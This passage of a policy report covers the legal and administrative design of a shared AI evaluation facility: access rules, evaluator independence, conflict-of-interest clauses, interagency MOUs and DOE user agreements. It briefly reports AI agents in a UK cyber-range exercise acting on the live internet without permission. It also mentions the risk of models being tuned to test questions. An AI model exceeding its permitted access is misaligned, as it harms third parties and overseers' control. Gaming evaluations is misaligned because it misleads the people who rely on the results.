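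One result was a tunnel complex at Ames in California, which opened in 1956 and tested aircraft models from the Douglas DC-8 onwards, according to Invention & Technology. The Act also allowed up to $10 million for tunnels on university campuses, and the Committee could transfer ownership of these to the universities, so academic researchers did not have to compete with aircraft companies for all their tunnel time.

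NASA's later rules classified projects rather than organisations. A company's test counted as a government project, and was free, if an agency had requested it and supported the work through a contract or letter of intent. Any runs the company wanted beyond the agency's request counted as a company project, and the company paid for them. An evaluation facility could copy this rule directly. A commercial evaluator might then use the facility on one set of terms when working for the energy department and on another when working for a developer the next month.

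NASA (2008) required companies to explain the technical need for a test and why they needed a NASA wind tunnel, and to submit a safety report. The center recorded every company request and its outcome. A similar rule for AI facilities, requiring developers to justify their need, would keep them from using scarce public machines for work they could do on their own.

The comparison with NASA's wind tunnels fails in two ways. Tunnel results can help a designer build a better aircraft, but a developer who learns the questions in an AI test may build a model that only does better on those questions. Developers should therefore see their scores and a description of the failures, but not the unpublished tasks. NASA also gave the company the only set of final results. An evaluation facility that did this would have no record to consult if the model later caused harm.

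The clause giving industry a right of access is still in the U.S. Code, but in May 2008 NASA removed the detailed regulation and left priorities and charges to agency manuals (NASA, 2008). Manuals are easier to update, but outsiders have less chance to object to changes, so a charter should at least name the classes of users that may apply.

### NAIRR's eligibility rules

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers computing, data and training. Its design began with the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), which proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

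Under the plan, users had to be based in the US and belong to one of these groups:

- universities and colleges
- nonprofits
- federal agencies and FFRDCs
- state, local and tribal agencies
- startups and small businesses with certain federal research grants.

Researchers at larger companies could have limited access for work in the public interest. If capacity allowed, people who did not qualify could buy time. The Task Force also wanted larger requests to get more scrutiny. Staff would approve a request worth about $1,000 within two weeks, while panels would meet quarterly to review large ones.

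These rules would exclude some useful evaluators. A new testing company without a federal grant would have to pay or show a public interest, and a foreign institute could not normally apply. Quarterly panels are also too slow when a developer offers a model for 30 days. It would be better to vet teams once a year, before any model is available, and then spend a few days checking each project.

NAIRR is now a working program, though smaller than the Task Force planned. A pilot began in January 2024 and was due to end in January 2026, but it is becoming permanent, Government Executive (2026) reports. It has served about 900 research teams and educators, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run the program, or $7 million a year, about an eighth of the Task Force's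 lowest estimate for operations. Other grants pay for some of the machines. CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer* describes one that cost the foundation $20 million and will offer at least 90% of its capacity nationally through peer review.

The pilot kept most of the proposed eligibility list, but ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from Argonne's computing facility, warns that individual resources may have their own rules. The program's partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Separate rules for each resource are reasonable for general research, but a developer that donates credits to an evaluation facility should not decide which qualified users may spend them, because it could exclude its critics.

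### What users may do

A facility can admit many kinds of users if its purpose is narrow. Idaho National Laboratory's computing facility, which became an Energy Department user facility in November 2026, accepts companies, universities, laboratories and agencies but is dedicated to nuclear energy research (The Vanguard USA's *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility* (2026)).

An evaluation facility should allow people to use it only for evaluating AI systems, building tests and repeating earlier results. Researchers who simply need chips can apply to NAIRR. The facility should forbid users to train commercial products on its machines, collect a model's outputs in order to copy the model, or advertise a result as government approval.

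### Does admission make an evaluator independent?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) offers a framework for deciding who may use a facility and for what. It calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests and continue the work over time.

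The framework distinguishes two kinds of power. Design authority means choosing the harms, tasks, measures and scoring. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, funding and access to models. A group with neither may only supply data or labour to someone else's project, which is called "extractive collaboration". In "dependent innovation", a group designs an evaluation but relies on others to run it. In "constrained independence", a group has both kinds of power but limited resources. Some groups run tests that others designed.

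Adan and colleagues applied this to 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025. Projects with authority over design but not infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Only two projects rated high, and neither was large. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a grant to pay for about 20 accelerator-hours for its speech recognition study, and the South African SAfriSenti team combined its university's hardware with rented cloud machines.

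The Kenyan case is closer to a shared facility. In July 2025, Singapore and the UK led a joint test of AI agents by a network of government AI institutes. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Its staff were credited as co-authors. But the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and set the scoring, and no public record shows that Kenya has a right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools. Four non-lead institutes had a substantial role in the design, and Kenya's was the only one of them that did not run models.

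The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the grader. National wealth doesn't fully explain the division of work, since Canada also has no documented role in running models in any of the network's three exercises.

The researchers acknowledge most of the limits of their evidence. They worked from public documents, which can't show whether Kenya chose its role or had to accept it. Twelve projects are too few for statistical analysis. The link between infrastructure and independence is also partly true by definition, because the researchers count the ability to run tests as part of independence. Nothing in the records shows that Kenya would have reached different conclusions with its own machines.

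An evaluator at a shared facility may still be independent under the framework, even though the host owns the machines. The researchers treat an evaluator as holding infrastructure authority if it controls the resources for the funded period and the provider can't withdraw them at will. They say a philanthropic grant meets this test, while a company's free credits meet it only partly. A fixed allocation that the host could not revoke without good cause would probably meet it too.

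Admission to a facility does not by itself make an evaluator independent, but admission on the right terms could make it independent for the length of a project. NASA's wind tunnels offer some support for this. The agency owned and ran them, but its rules gave users the "greatest possible freedom" to choose the number and order of runs, subject to safety and practical limits. An evaluation facility should likewise let users bring their own tasks and graders, and inspect the code of any tool the host supplies. If the facility needs comparable results, it can also ask every user to run a small common test.

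Renewal is a harder problem because an evaluator who hopes for another year has a reason not to criticise the host or upset a developer the host wants to please. Reviewers from outside the host should decide renewals by published criteria, several months before access ends, and should judge the quality of the work regardless of whom it embarrassed. The host should be able to suspend a user early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, and the user should have a right of appeal. Users should also keep their tasks and logs, and have a year after the project to rerun disputed results.

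Even these terms would not protect an evaluator if the developer withdrew the model. The host can promise machines and staff, but it can promise continued access to a closed model only if its agreement with the developer allows it.

### Admitting foreign government bodies

American precedents are cautious about foreign users. NASA generally refused foreign companies whose tests had no connection to American government or industry, and it reviewed consortia of American and foreign companies for consistency with foreign policy. The European Charter lets facilities restrict access for research security but treats users from different countries as a normal part of shared science.

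A complete ban on foreign users would weaken an evaluation facility, because the host's staff can't judge every language or local form of fraud. Foreign bodies could start with released and open-weight models, on tests that contain no classified material, then move to unreleased models if the developer and the host government consent. The facility should let them run models directly and lead at least one part of any joint exercise, as Adan and colleagues recommend. They would not need to take model weights home.

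The host government will almost certainly insist on a right to refuse, so the charter should at least set the same 30-day limit for that decision as for appeals.

### A rule on conflicts of interest

Conflicts are common among evaluators because developers have most of the money and all the closed models, so a ban on everyone with a tie to a developer would go too far. The following draft instead separates paid work from independent work:

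1. Applicants must declare any money, free computing, shares or employment that they or their team have received in the past two years, or expect to receive, from the developer of the model or a direct competitor.
2. No payment may depend on the result of the test or on the model's release.
3. If the developer pays for the test, or can edit or block the report, the facility will treat the project as the developer's own. The developer must pay the full cost, and nobody may describe the result as independent.
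4. If the developer is not paying for the test, but it or a competitor employs a team member or has supplied more than 5% of the evaluator's income in the past two years, a team without such ties must check the main findings.
5. The facility will publish the declared interests with the report. If the report is private, it will list them in an annual register.
6. Nobody may review applications, renewals or appeals that concern a developer in which they have a declared interest.

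Suppose a company with an income of $6 million over two years agrees to test, for $400,000, whether a developer's unreleased model helps people make biological weapons. The developer will pay half when the report is delivered and half when the model goes on sale. The second payment breaks the rule because an unfavorable report could delay the sale, so the company has to change the contract before applying for access.

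Once that is corrected, the company may use the facility, but the project counts as the developer's. The developer pays the full cost and may keep the report private, though the facility must pass on information about any grave danger. If the developer publishes the report, it must state that the developer paid for the work. A few months later, the company applies to test the developer's next model with a charity's money. The developer's earlier payment made up 6.7% of the company's income, so another team must check the findings before anyone calls them independent.

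Free credits are harder to classify. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a test of African languages whose designers used free OpenAI credits to evaluate models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. Credits that any researcher can get on published terms should count as income, not as payment for the test. Otherwise, many university projects would be classed as the developer's own. A test with co-authors employed by the provider would still need the outside check.

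The strongest objection is that the rule would prevent audits that the law might require, such as those in the House draft of June 2026, from being called "independent". The facility could avoid this by collecting a fee from developers, choosing the evaluator itself and paying from the common fund. Developers would still bear the cost, but an evaluator would no longer need to please one of them to get its next contract.

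## Writing agreements between government agencies

An agency that wants to test AI models on another agency's machines needs a written agreement, even though both belong to the same government. Each has its own budget and legal powers, and usually neither can give the other orders. American agencies use three kinds of document. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what the agencies intend to do together, an interagency agreement lets one pay the other for work, and a user agreement sets the terms for an agency's staff to use a facility.

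### What each document does

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) usually creates no legal duty and transfers no money. It is useful early on, when agencies need to divide up the work and name contacts but don't yet know which tests they will run. They can often sign one quickly because they don't have to secure funding first.

Once one agency has to pay another, it needs legal authority. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31*, money can move from one appropriation account to another only when a law allows it. The usual law is the Economy Act of 1932, which applies when no more specific one does, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *The Economy Act* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Economy Act Agreements for Purchasing Goods or Services* lists four conditions for an order:

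- the ordering agency has the money
- the order is in the government's best interest
- the other agency can do the work itself or hire someone who can
- no company could do it as conveniently or cheaply under contract.

The comparison with companies is likely to cause an evaluation facility the most trouble. Few companies could run a classified test of what a model knows about nuclear weapons, but many rent out chips, and firms such as Irregular sell cyber testing. An agency that wanted only the facility's chips might struggle to justify the order.

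The cost comparison also takes time. In 2003 Congress ordered a review of whether this step was making it harder for the Forest Service to get Air Force firefighting equipment, and told the White House budget office to look for ways to speed up the process. Agencies face similar time pressure when a developer lends a model for 30 days, so they should compare costs before the loan begins.

The agency buying the work may pay before or after it is done, but the final payment must match the actual cost. *Economy Act Agreements for Providing Goods or Services*, archived Commerce Department guidance, adds that the price must cover direct and indirect costs, that nobody can waive this rule, and that the agency doing the work may not make a profit.

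A buyer can lose the use of money committed to these orders at the end of the financial year. When the appropriation expires, the commitment lapses for any work that the other agency has neither done nor contracted for. Suppose the Transportation Department orders $600,000 of testing in July with money that expires on 30 September. The developer delivers the model late, and by the deadline the facility has committed only $200,000 to the work. The other $400,000 is no longer available for the order, and Transportation generally can't spend expired money on a new one. It could avoid the problem by ordering earlier in the year or using money that lasts longer.

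An agency needs a user agreement when its own staff will work on the facility's machines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee uses one master agreement for all its user facilities and adds a document for any project that involves payment. The version for federal agencies leaves out the clauses on liability and indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) and clarifies who owns intellectual property. Federal agencies generally can't make open-ended promises to cover losses, because they could end up owing money that Congress never provided. ORNL has a separate version for federal laboratories run by contractors.

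The risk of damage remains when agencies leave out these clauses. In UK AISI's cyber range exercise, some agents acted on the live internet without permission. If an agent did that and damaged a hospital's network, no standard clause would determine who should deal with the hospital's claim, so the agencies need to agree on this before the test.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory charges users the full cost in advance if they don't intend to publish their results. An agency testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon can't publish everything, even though it has no commercial secret to protect. A shared facility should create a separate category for this work, or agencies may have to pay as if they were companies.

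One project may need all three documents. For example, two departments could use an MOU to agree which of them will test for biological risks. Staff from one would sign the other's user agreement to run the model, and the departments would use an interagency agreement to pay the host's biologists to mark the answers.

### The agreement between Energy and Commerce

The main American precedent is the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department, which took effect in August 2024. Commerce had a new AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) but few computers, while Energy had 17 national laboratories, four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers and long experience with nuclear weapons.

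Under the MOU, Energy leads classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats. Commerce leads unclassified tests for most other risks, including chemical, biological and cyber threats and loss of control. Energy also performs classified and unclassified chemical and biological tests, so the departments have to coordinate on the unclassified ones, which Commerce leads. Neither department leads classified cyber tests.

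On behalf of both departments, Commerce also leads negotiations with developers for access to their models. It is supposed to introduce outside organisations, such as foreign governments and third-party evaluators, to Energy where this helps the work. The departments' coordinators plan to meet at least once a year.

These terms are less generous than they look when a tester has a deadline. The table shows what each side could expect if a developer lends a model for 30 days and Commerce wants to run it on Energy's chips.

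| Need | What the MOU provides | What nobody could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Energy's "best effort within existing processes" | A number of hours, a start date or priority over scientists |
| Classified cloud systems | Information about them for staff with clearance and a need to know, and the same best effort on access | Clearance or a place on the system by a set date |
| Laboratory specialists | Staff who take part at Energy's direction, within the terms of the laboratories' contracts | A particular expert or a fixed number of days |
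| The model, for Energy's own tests | Commerce leads the negotiations for both departments | Access, if the developer agrees to deal only with Commerce |
| Results of Energy's classified tests | A briefing for Commerce staff with clearance, where necessary and appropriate | The full report, or permission to publish part of it |
| Money | Each department pays its own costs | Reimbursement |
| Continued cooperation | A five-year term | More than 30 days' notice before the other side leaves |

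The MOU expressly creates no legally binding obligations and has no procedure for settling disputes. Everything in it depends on the departments having money and staff to spare. If the departments need to exchange a company's secrets, their coordinators and lawyers must negotiate any further agreement needed to protect the information. If that negotiation starts on the day the model arrives, it could take up much of the 30 days.

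One argument for weak terms like these is that agreeing to a fixed share for Commerce would probably have taken much longer, because Energy has already promised time on its supercomputers to scientists. The departments also needed each other, since Commerce dealt with the developers and Energy had the machines, so both have a practical reason to cooperate whether or not a court could make them. The arrangement works less well when the people in charge change or someone else takes over part of the job, and both have happened since 2024.

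### Is it still in force?

The MOU is set to run until August 2029. Neither department appears to have announced its end or confirmed that it still applies. The MOU cites President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But the departments signed it under their statutory powers, so revoking the order would not by itself have ended the agreement.

The two departments kept working together. In May 2025 the sponsors of a Senate bill described an "ongoing collaboration" between NIST and Energy to evaluate AI models, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A year later NIST said that evaluators from across government could take part in the center's tests. But neither statement links a particular test to the MOU, and the departments don't seem to have published how much computing Energy supplied, so outsiders can't tell whether "best effort" was enough.

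The U.S. Departments of Energy and Commerce intended to announce their memorandum of understanding (MOU) within 30 days of signing it. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) appeared on 30 October, 69 days after the last dated signature. A late press release does no harm, but a late answer to a request for computing time could prevent a tester from doing the evaluation at all. The MOU treats both the announcement and the answer as intentions, not obligations.

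NIST and the Department of Energy's Office of Science signed another MOU in 2026, which NIST announced that August. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House program to speed up research with AI, and covers fields such as biotechnology, quantum science and new materials. NIST doesn't list frontier model testing among those fields, so this agreement probably supplements the 2024 one rather than replacing it.

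A presidential order has changed the division of work more than either department has. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of its classified cyber tests. They must consult Commerce, but the order doesn't name Energy, which can take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate". The order fills the 2024 MOU's gap on classified cyber tests, but with agencies that didn't sign the MOU.

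The order also told these agencies to design a voluntary framework for getting models from developers. A month earlier, NIST had described its center as industry's main contact in government for testing. Commerce can still negotiate for itself and Energy, but a developer may also get a separate request from the agencies acting under the order. The MOU can't settle which request takes priority, because it covers only two departments and binds them loosely.

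Commerce's own role may shrink further. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

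The departments can't transfer the 2024 MOU unless both consent in writing. If the center's leaders took the evaluation work to the White House, they would lose even Energy's promise to make its best effort. They could ask for a new agreement, and a request from the White House would be hard to refuse. But university groups and smaller agencies that relied on Commerce to introduce them to Energy would have to start again.

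### Would the TEST AI Act fix it?

Five senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) in May 2025. The bill would require NIST to run a pilot program of testbeds, in coordination with the Department of Energy, to develop standards for measuring the AI systems that federal agencies use. The secretaries of Commerce and Energy would have 180 days to sign a memorandum of understanding. They would have to reassess it within two years of the pilot's start and every two years after that.

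This would improve on the 2024 agreement in some respects. The departments would have a legal duty to keep an agreement in place, so a new secretary could not let it lapse. The MOU would have to ensure access to Energy's facilities and staff, a stronger standard than best effort, and it would cover other federal agencies as well as NIST. Regular reassessment would also help, since a two-year cycle would have required the departments to review the 2024 MOU in August 2026, two months after EO 14409 changed who does what.

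The bill would ensure access only "as determined by the Secretary of Energy". If NIST asked for 50,000 accelerator-hours and the Secretary decided that it needed 5,000, providing 5,000 would satisfy the MOU. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision and provides no way to appeal it. It also authorises no money, so Energy would have to pay for the extra work from its existing budget or charge for it.

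The Department of Energy has good reasons to want some discretion, since it is responsible for the security of the weapons laboratories and has to keep its promises to other users. A better clause would guarantee a minimum time each year. It would let the Secretary refuse a particular request only for listed reasons, such as a security risk, and require the refusal to be in writing and within a few days.

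The bill could also leave NIST little time to build the testbeds. After the secretaries sign the MOU, Commerce would have 90 days to set up a working group of at most ten people, who would then have a year to write a strategy for the standards. If everyone used all the time allowed, the strategy would be ready 635 days after the bill became law. The testbeds must follow the strategy and are due after two years, so NIST would have about three months to build them, while UK AISI needed five months for Zero Energy alone.

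The bill does little to support testing dangerous models before release. It has no provisions for obtaining a model from its developer. *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, a summary of an earlier version from the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján, included classified testbeds where necessary, but the 2025 text doesn't mention them.

The TEST AI Act is unlikely to pass soon. LegiList's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no action by late June 2026 after the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Like H.R. 9363, the bill will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass it first.

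Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal prefer to put the work in one department. Their bill would require the Department of Energy to set up its own program for evaluating advanced AI, and Hawley wants reporting and monitoring to be mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Energy would then depend less on the Department of Commerce for models. Other agencies would still need agreements to use the program, and would have one fewer alternative if Energy turned them down.

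### Agreements among many agencies

Ten agencies that each wanted to work with all the others would need 45 two-party agreements, and every reorganisation would put several out of date. A shared facility could instead have one master agreement that each agency joins by signing an annex.

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce already brings together many of the likely members. The AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024 and chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to contribute expertise and equipment, and to develop tests and conduct red-teaming exercises together. The group has since expanded.

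TRAINS seems a good place to settle who tests what. It includes two of the three agencies that EO 14409 put in charge of classified cyber tests, though the Treasury was not a founding member. A taskforce is less suited to dividing up scarce machines, because its chair has no authority over the other agencies' budgets. NIST's announcement describes contributions from each member but mentions neither a minimum amount nor a right to use another member's equipment. The chair may also be in a weak position to ask for more while the center has so little money and no permanent director.

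The center has a different arrangement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of government. They signed an MOU in March 2026 to improve testing on USAi, GSA's secure platform where agencies can try out AI tools before adopting them. The center will develop guidelines for assessing systems before agencies use them and tools for measuring how well they work afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). It will also choose and interpret benchmarks and do some hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*.

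More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). One MOU can therefore bring the center's methods to about 40 agencies, none of which has to negotiate with the center. A shared evaluation facility could copy this arrangement by letting one agency manage accounts and paperwork for all the others.

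The comparison has limits because USAi is for everyday tools such as chatbots and document summaries, which an agency can try without clearance, an unreleased model or a cyber range. The cost of helping 40 agencies could also burden such a small center, and NIST's announcement doesn't mention payment. If requests for hands-on testing grow, GSA could pay for them through an Economy Act order, which would also show how much each agency wants the tests.

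### Checklist for a multi-agency agreement

The following clauses would suit a facility that several agencies share. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Parties and successors.** Define each party by its function, and let the agreement pass automatically to any office that takes the function over. H.R. 9363 would rename the US center yet again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call reports.
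2. **Binding terms.** Mark which clauses are promises and which are only intentions. Put payments in an interagency agreement and working conditions in a user agreement, and attach both to the master agreement so that agencies sign everything at once.
3. **Lead agencies.** Name one lead for each risk, separately for classified and unclassified tests. If the lead can't start within five working days of receiving a model, a named deputy takes over.
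4. **Access to models.** Say who negotiates with developers, and require that agency to seek permission for every party that may need to test the model. List any party that the developer has excluded.
5. **Computing time.** Reserve a minimum share for agencies other than the host, perhaps 15% of accelerator-hours each year. The host answers urgent requests within two working days and gives written reasons for refusing one.
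6. **Staff and clearances.** State how many days of specialist help each agency will provide. Keep an up-to-date list of people with clearance, and agree in advance to accept each other's clearances where the law allows.
7. **Money.** For each order, state the legal authority, the estimated cost, the maximum and the date when the money expires. The facility must warn the buyer before costs exceed the estimate and stop work if necessary, as archived guidance from USGS, the US Geological Survey, also provides. If the facility hires a company, say which agency manages the contract.
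8. **Accidents.** Say who can stop a test, who contacts anyone it has harmed and who handles their claims. The power to stop a test should belong to someone on duty whenever an agent is running.
9. **Secrets.** Sign one confidentiality agreement before any model arrives, with standard markings for developers' information and a list of who may see it.
10. **Findings.** Give each agency the right to use the results of tests it took part in. The lead publishes the unclassified findings by the facility's normal deadline, and an agency that disagrees with them may add a short statement.
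11. **Disputes.** The agencies' coordinators have two working days to settle a disagreement, and the heads of the agencies have another five. After that, a named official outside all the agencies involved decides. Tests already under way continue unless someone has stopped them for safety.
12. **New members and guests.** Let another agency join by signing the annex, without reopening the main text. Allow any member to sponsor a university or nonprofit, and let the guest keep its place until the project ends even if the sponsor leaves.
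13. **Records.** Publish the hours that each agency requested and received every year, with the average wait for an answer. Classified projects can appear as a single total.
14. **Term and exit.** Set a five-year term, with a review every year and within 60 days of any new law or order that changes an agency's role. An agency must give six months' notice before leaving, finish the tests it has started and return or destroy other parties' data.

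## Writing agreements with universities, nonprofits and companies

An outside group must sign a contract with the operator before using a public facility. The contract settles who pays, who may publish the results, who owns any inventions and who covers the cost of an accident. Negotiating these points separately with every user might take longer than a 30-day loan of a model.

The Department of Energy has dealt with a milder version of this problem. In October 2008 it approved two model contracts, one for research that users intend to publish and one for research they want to keep private, according to its *U.S. Energy Department Streamlines Access to High-Tech User Facilities* (2008). It had 34 designated user facilities at the time, and those of its Office of Science alone served more than 20,000 people a year. Some facilities had used similar contracts for well over a decade, but the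 new versions applied at every designated facility, so users could sign the same terms everywhere with little or no negotiation.

Patent law made standard terms even more useful. Federal law normally gives the Department of Energy ownership of inventions that outsiders make in research at its laboratories. A class waiver gives up that claim for a whole group of users, so they don't have to request an exception for each project. By 2008 the department had several waivers for different facilities and kinds of work, the oldest from 1983. Its *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights* (2008) replaced those for non-proprietary use, and its second *Class Waiver* (2008) replaced the one for proprietary use. An evaluation facility run by another agency would not need these waivers, but it could copy the contracts attached to them.

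### The two user agreements

The non-proprietary agreement is for people who intend to publish in the open scientific literature and are not developing a particular product. The user and the laboratory don't pay each other. The department pays for the equipment and the laboratory's staff, who may collaborate in the research, and users pay their own costs.

In return, the government receives "unlimited rights" in the technical data that users produce or specifically use in the project. It may copy or disclose this data for any purpose. Users can own their inventions, but the government gets a free licence to use them. It also keeps march-in rights, which let it require the owner to license an invention to others in certain circumstances.

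The model agreement protects users' right to publish more strongly than it enforces their duty to do so. Users and the laboratory must show each other their drafts 14 days before publication, but neither can block the other's paper. SLAC's *DOE Non-Proprietary User Agreement Required to Access National User Facilities* (2022), a guide from a Stanford-run laboratory in California, explains that the clause requires only notice. SLAC also tells users that they must publish their results, but the agreement sets no deadline for a paper and doesn't expressly require one. It requires only a non-proprietary report to the department and the laboratory at the end of the project.

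Under the proprietary agreement, users pay the full cost, at least partly in advance, and may mark their data as private. The government gets no licence to their inventions, except for anything they build into the facility and leave there. Users must still deliver a non-proprietary report describing the work. The department reasons that the research belongs to whoever paid for it, and that the fees reduce the public's share of the running costs.

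Proprietary users can't do joint research with laboratory scientists. Staff may operate a machine for them if training them would take too long or endanger people or equipment. Berkeley Lab applies this rule at its Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience center, by letting staff give technical help but not generate data. Nearly all of the Foundry's projects are non-proprietary, and proprietary ones still have to pass peer review.

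The liability terms also differ, though neither agreement limits the amount a user may have to cover. Non-proprietary users must cover claims against the laboratory or the government to the extent that their own negligence or misconduct caused the harm. Proprietary users must cover all claims arising from the work unless the harm resulted directly from the fault of the laboratory or the government.

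The model contracts leave their duration blank. The *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a supercomputing facility at Berkeley Lab, lasts five years and renews automatically, so a university can sign once and then submit a proposal for each project. Either side can end either agreement without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice.

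### Clauses a laboratory may not change

Three asterisks mark the clauses that the department most wants to keep uniform. In the non-proprietary agreement they cover:

- users' property and materials
- scheduling
- liability
- patents and technical data
- site safety and the status of visiting staff
- export controls
- publications
- disputes, conflicts with other documents, and termination.

A laboratory can make minor changes to unmarked clauses, such as those on the scope of work and admission. Any change to a marked clause needs approval from one of the department's contracting officers, and the contract states in capital letters that requesting such a change will probably delay access.

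Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, tells users that the department treats the whole agreement as non-negotiable because, with hundreds of partner institutions, a concession to one could have unintended effects on the others. SLAC won't change the liability clause even for state universities, although the law may limit what some of them can promise. It tells institutions that need a change that they probably won't get access. But the clause applies only "to the extent permitted" by federal and state law, which should help some of them.

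Fixed terms work well when users have similar needs. They also protect small organisations, because a nonprofit with no lawyer gets the same terms as a large company that chooses the same agreement. They work badly for users whose projects don't fit the standard agreements, including those testing frontier models.

### CRADAs and strategic partnership projects

The department directs users who need more flexibility to two other kinds of contract. One, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), is for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The Department of Energy's order *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (August 2026) requires the work to benefit the facility's mission. At least one non-federal partner must contribute resources such as money, staff, equipment or intellectual property.

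Cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) let partners keep some jointly produced results private. The National Energy Technology Laboratory's model agreement, *Short Form CRADA* (2026), lets either partner mark new information as protected if it would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had it come from outside the government.

CRADAs are slower to arrange because the partners may need to negotiate licences to each other's existing inventions, the fields in which each can use new ones, and terms on American competitiveness. The department created its non-proprietary agreement partly to let scientists collaborate without these negotiations. It was also concerned that a partner's exclusive licence could stop a laboratory from working with others in the same field.

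In a strategic partnership project, formerly called "work for others", an outside customer pays the laboratory to do work. The Department of Energy has a separate waiver for these customers, the *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights* (2011), which covers rights in both patents and data.

The Department of Energy revised its rules for these projects in 2026. It must review projects that have elevated risks or don't use a scope of work it has already approved (*Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects*, 2026). A test of whether a model can help build a weapon would almost certainly need review. An evaluation facility should therefore get standard scopes approved for its common tests and ask the department in advance which risks would still require review.

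| Term | Non-proprietary user agreement | Proprietary user agreement | CRADA | Strategic partnership project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the research | User, alone or with laboratory scientists | User, though staff may operate equipment | Laboratory and partner together | Laboratory, for a customer |
| Cost | Department pays for the facility and its staff | User pays the full cost | Partner contributes money or other resources | Customer pays |
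| Results | User expected to publish, with 14 days' notice | User may keep them private but must deliver a non-proprietary report | Partners can protect commercially sensitive results | Customer can mark data as private |
| Inventions | User can own them, and the government gets a free licence | User can own them, with no general government licence | Partners negotiate | The 2011 waiver sets the customer's rights |
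| Liability | User covers its own negligence | User covers all claims except those caused by laboratory or government fault | Set by the agreement | Set by the agreement |
| Speed | Fast if the user accepts the standard terms | Fast if the user accepts the standard terms | Often slow | Faster with a scope approved in advance |

### The Genesis Mission's partnership terms

President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the Energy Secretary to standardise partnerships again, this time for AI, by developing terms for CRADAs or similar agreements, data use and model sharing. The order also calls for clear policies on who owns intellectual property, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments. Outside collaborators must meet uniform security rules and pass strict vetting.

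Standard terms for sharing models would be very useful to an evaluation facility. The order sets deadlines for identifying computers and demonstrating the platform, but not for these terms. The Secretary must report to the President on partnerships every year, starting in November 2026, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

The Department of Energy has mostly added new agreements instead of extending the 2008 ones. It first signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). In February 2026 it launched a consortium as a single point of access for partners, with working groups on model validation and other subjects (FedScoop, *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*). RTI International,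 which manages the hub that supports the consortium, says members will do joint technical work under "future project agreements".

Research teams that win funding sign one agreement with the Department of Energy and another among the collaborators to divide up the intellectual property (Department of Energy, *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*). National laboratories can also work under a "Bridge Agreement," which relies on the department's CRADA (cooperative research and development agreement) powers and helps determine their rights in data (Fermilab, *FFDG Prime Contract*). By October of its first year, the program had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

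The department can evidently create new kinds of contract quickly when the White House wants them. An evaluation facility could copy the two-part structure, with fixed terms for everyone and a short annex for each project. But it should put ownership in the fixed terms so that users don't have to negotiate it for every project.

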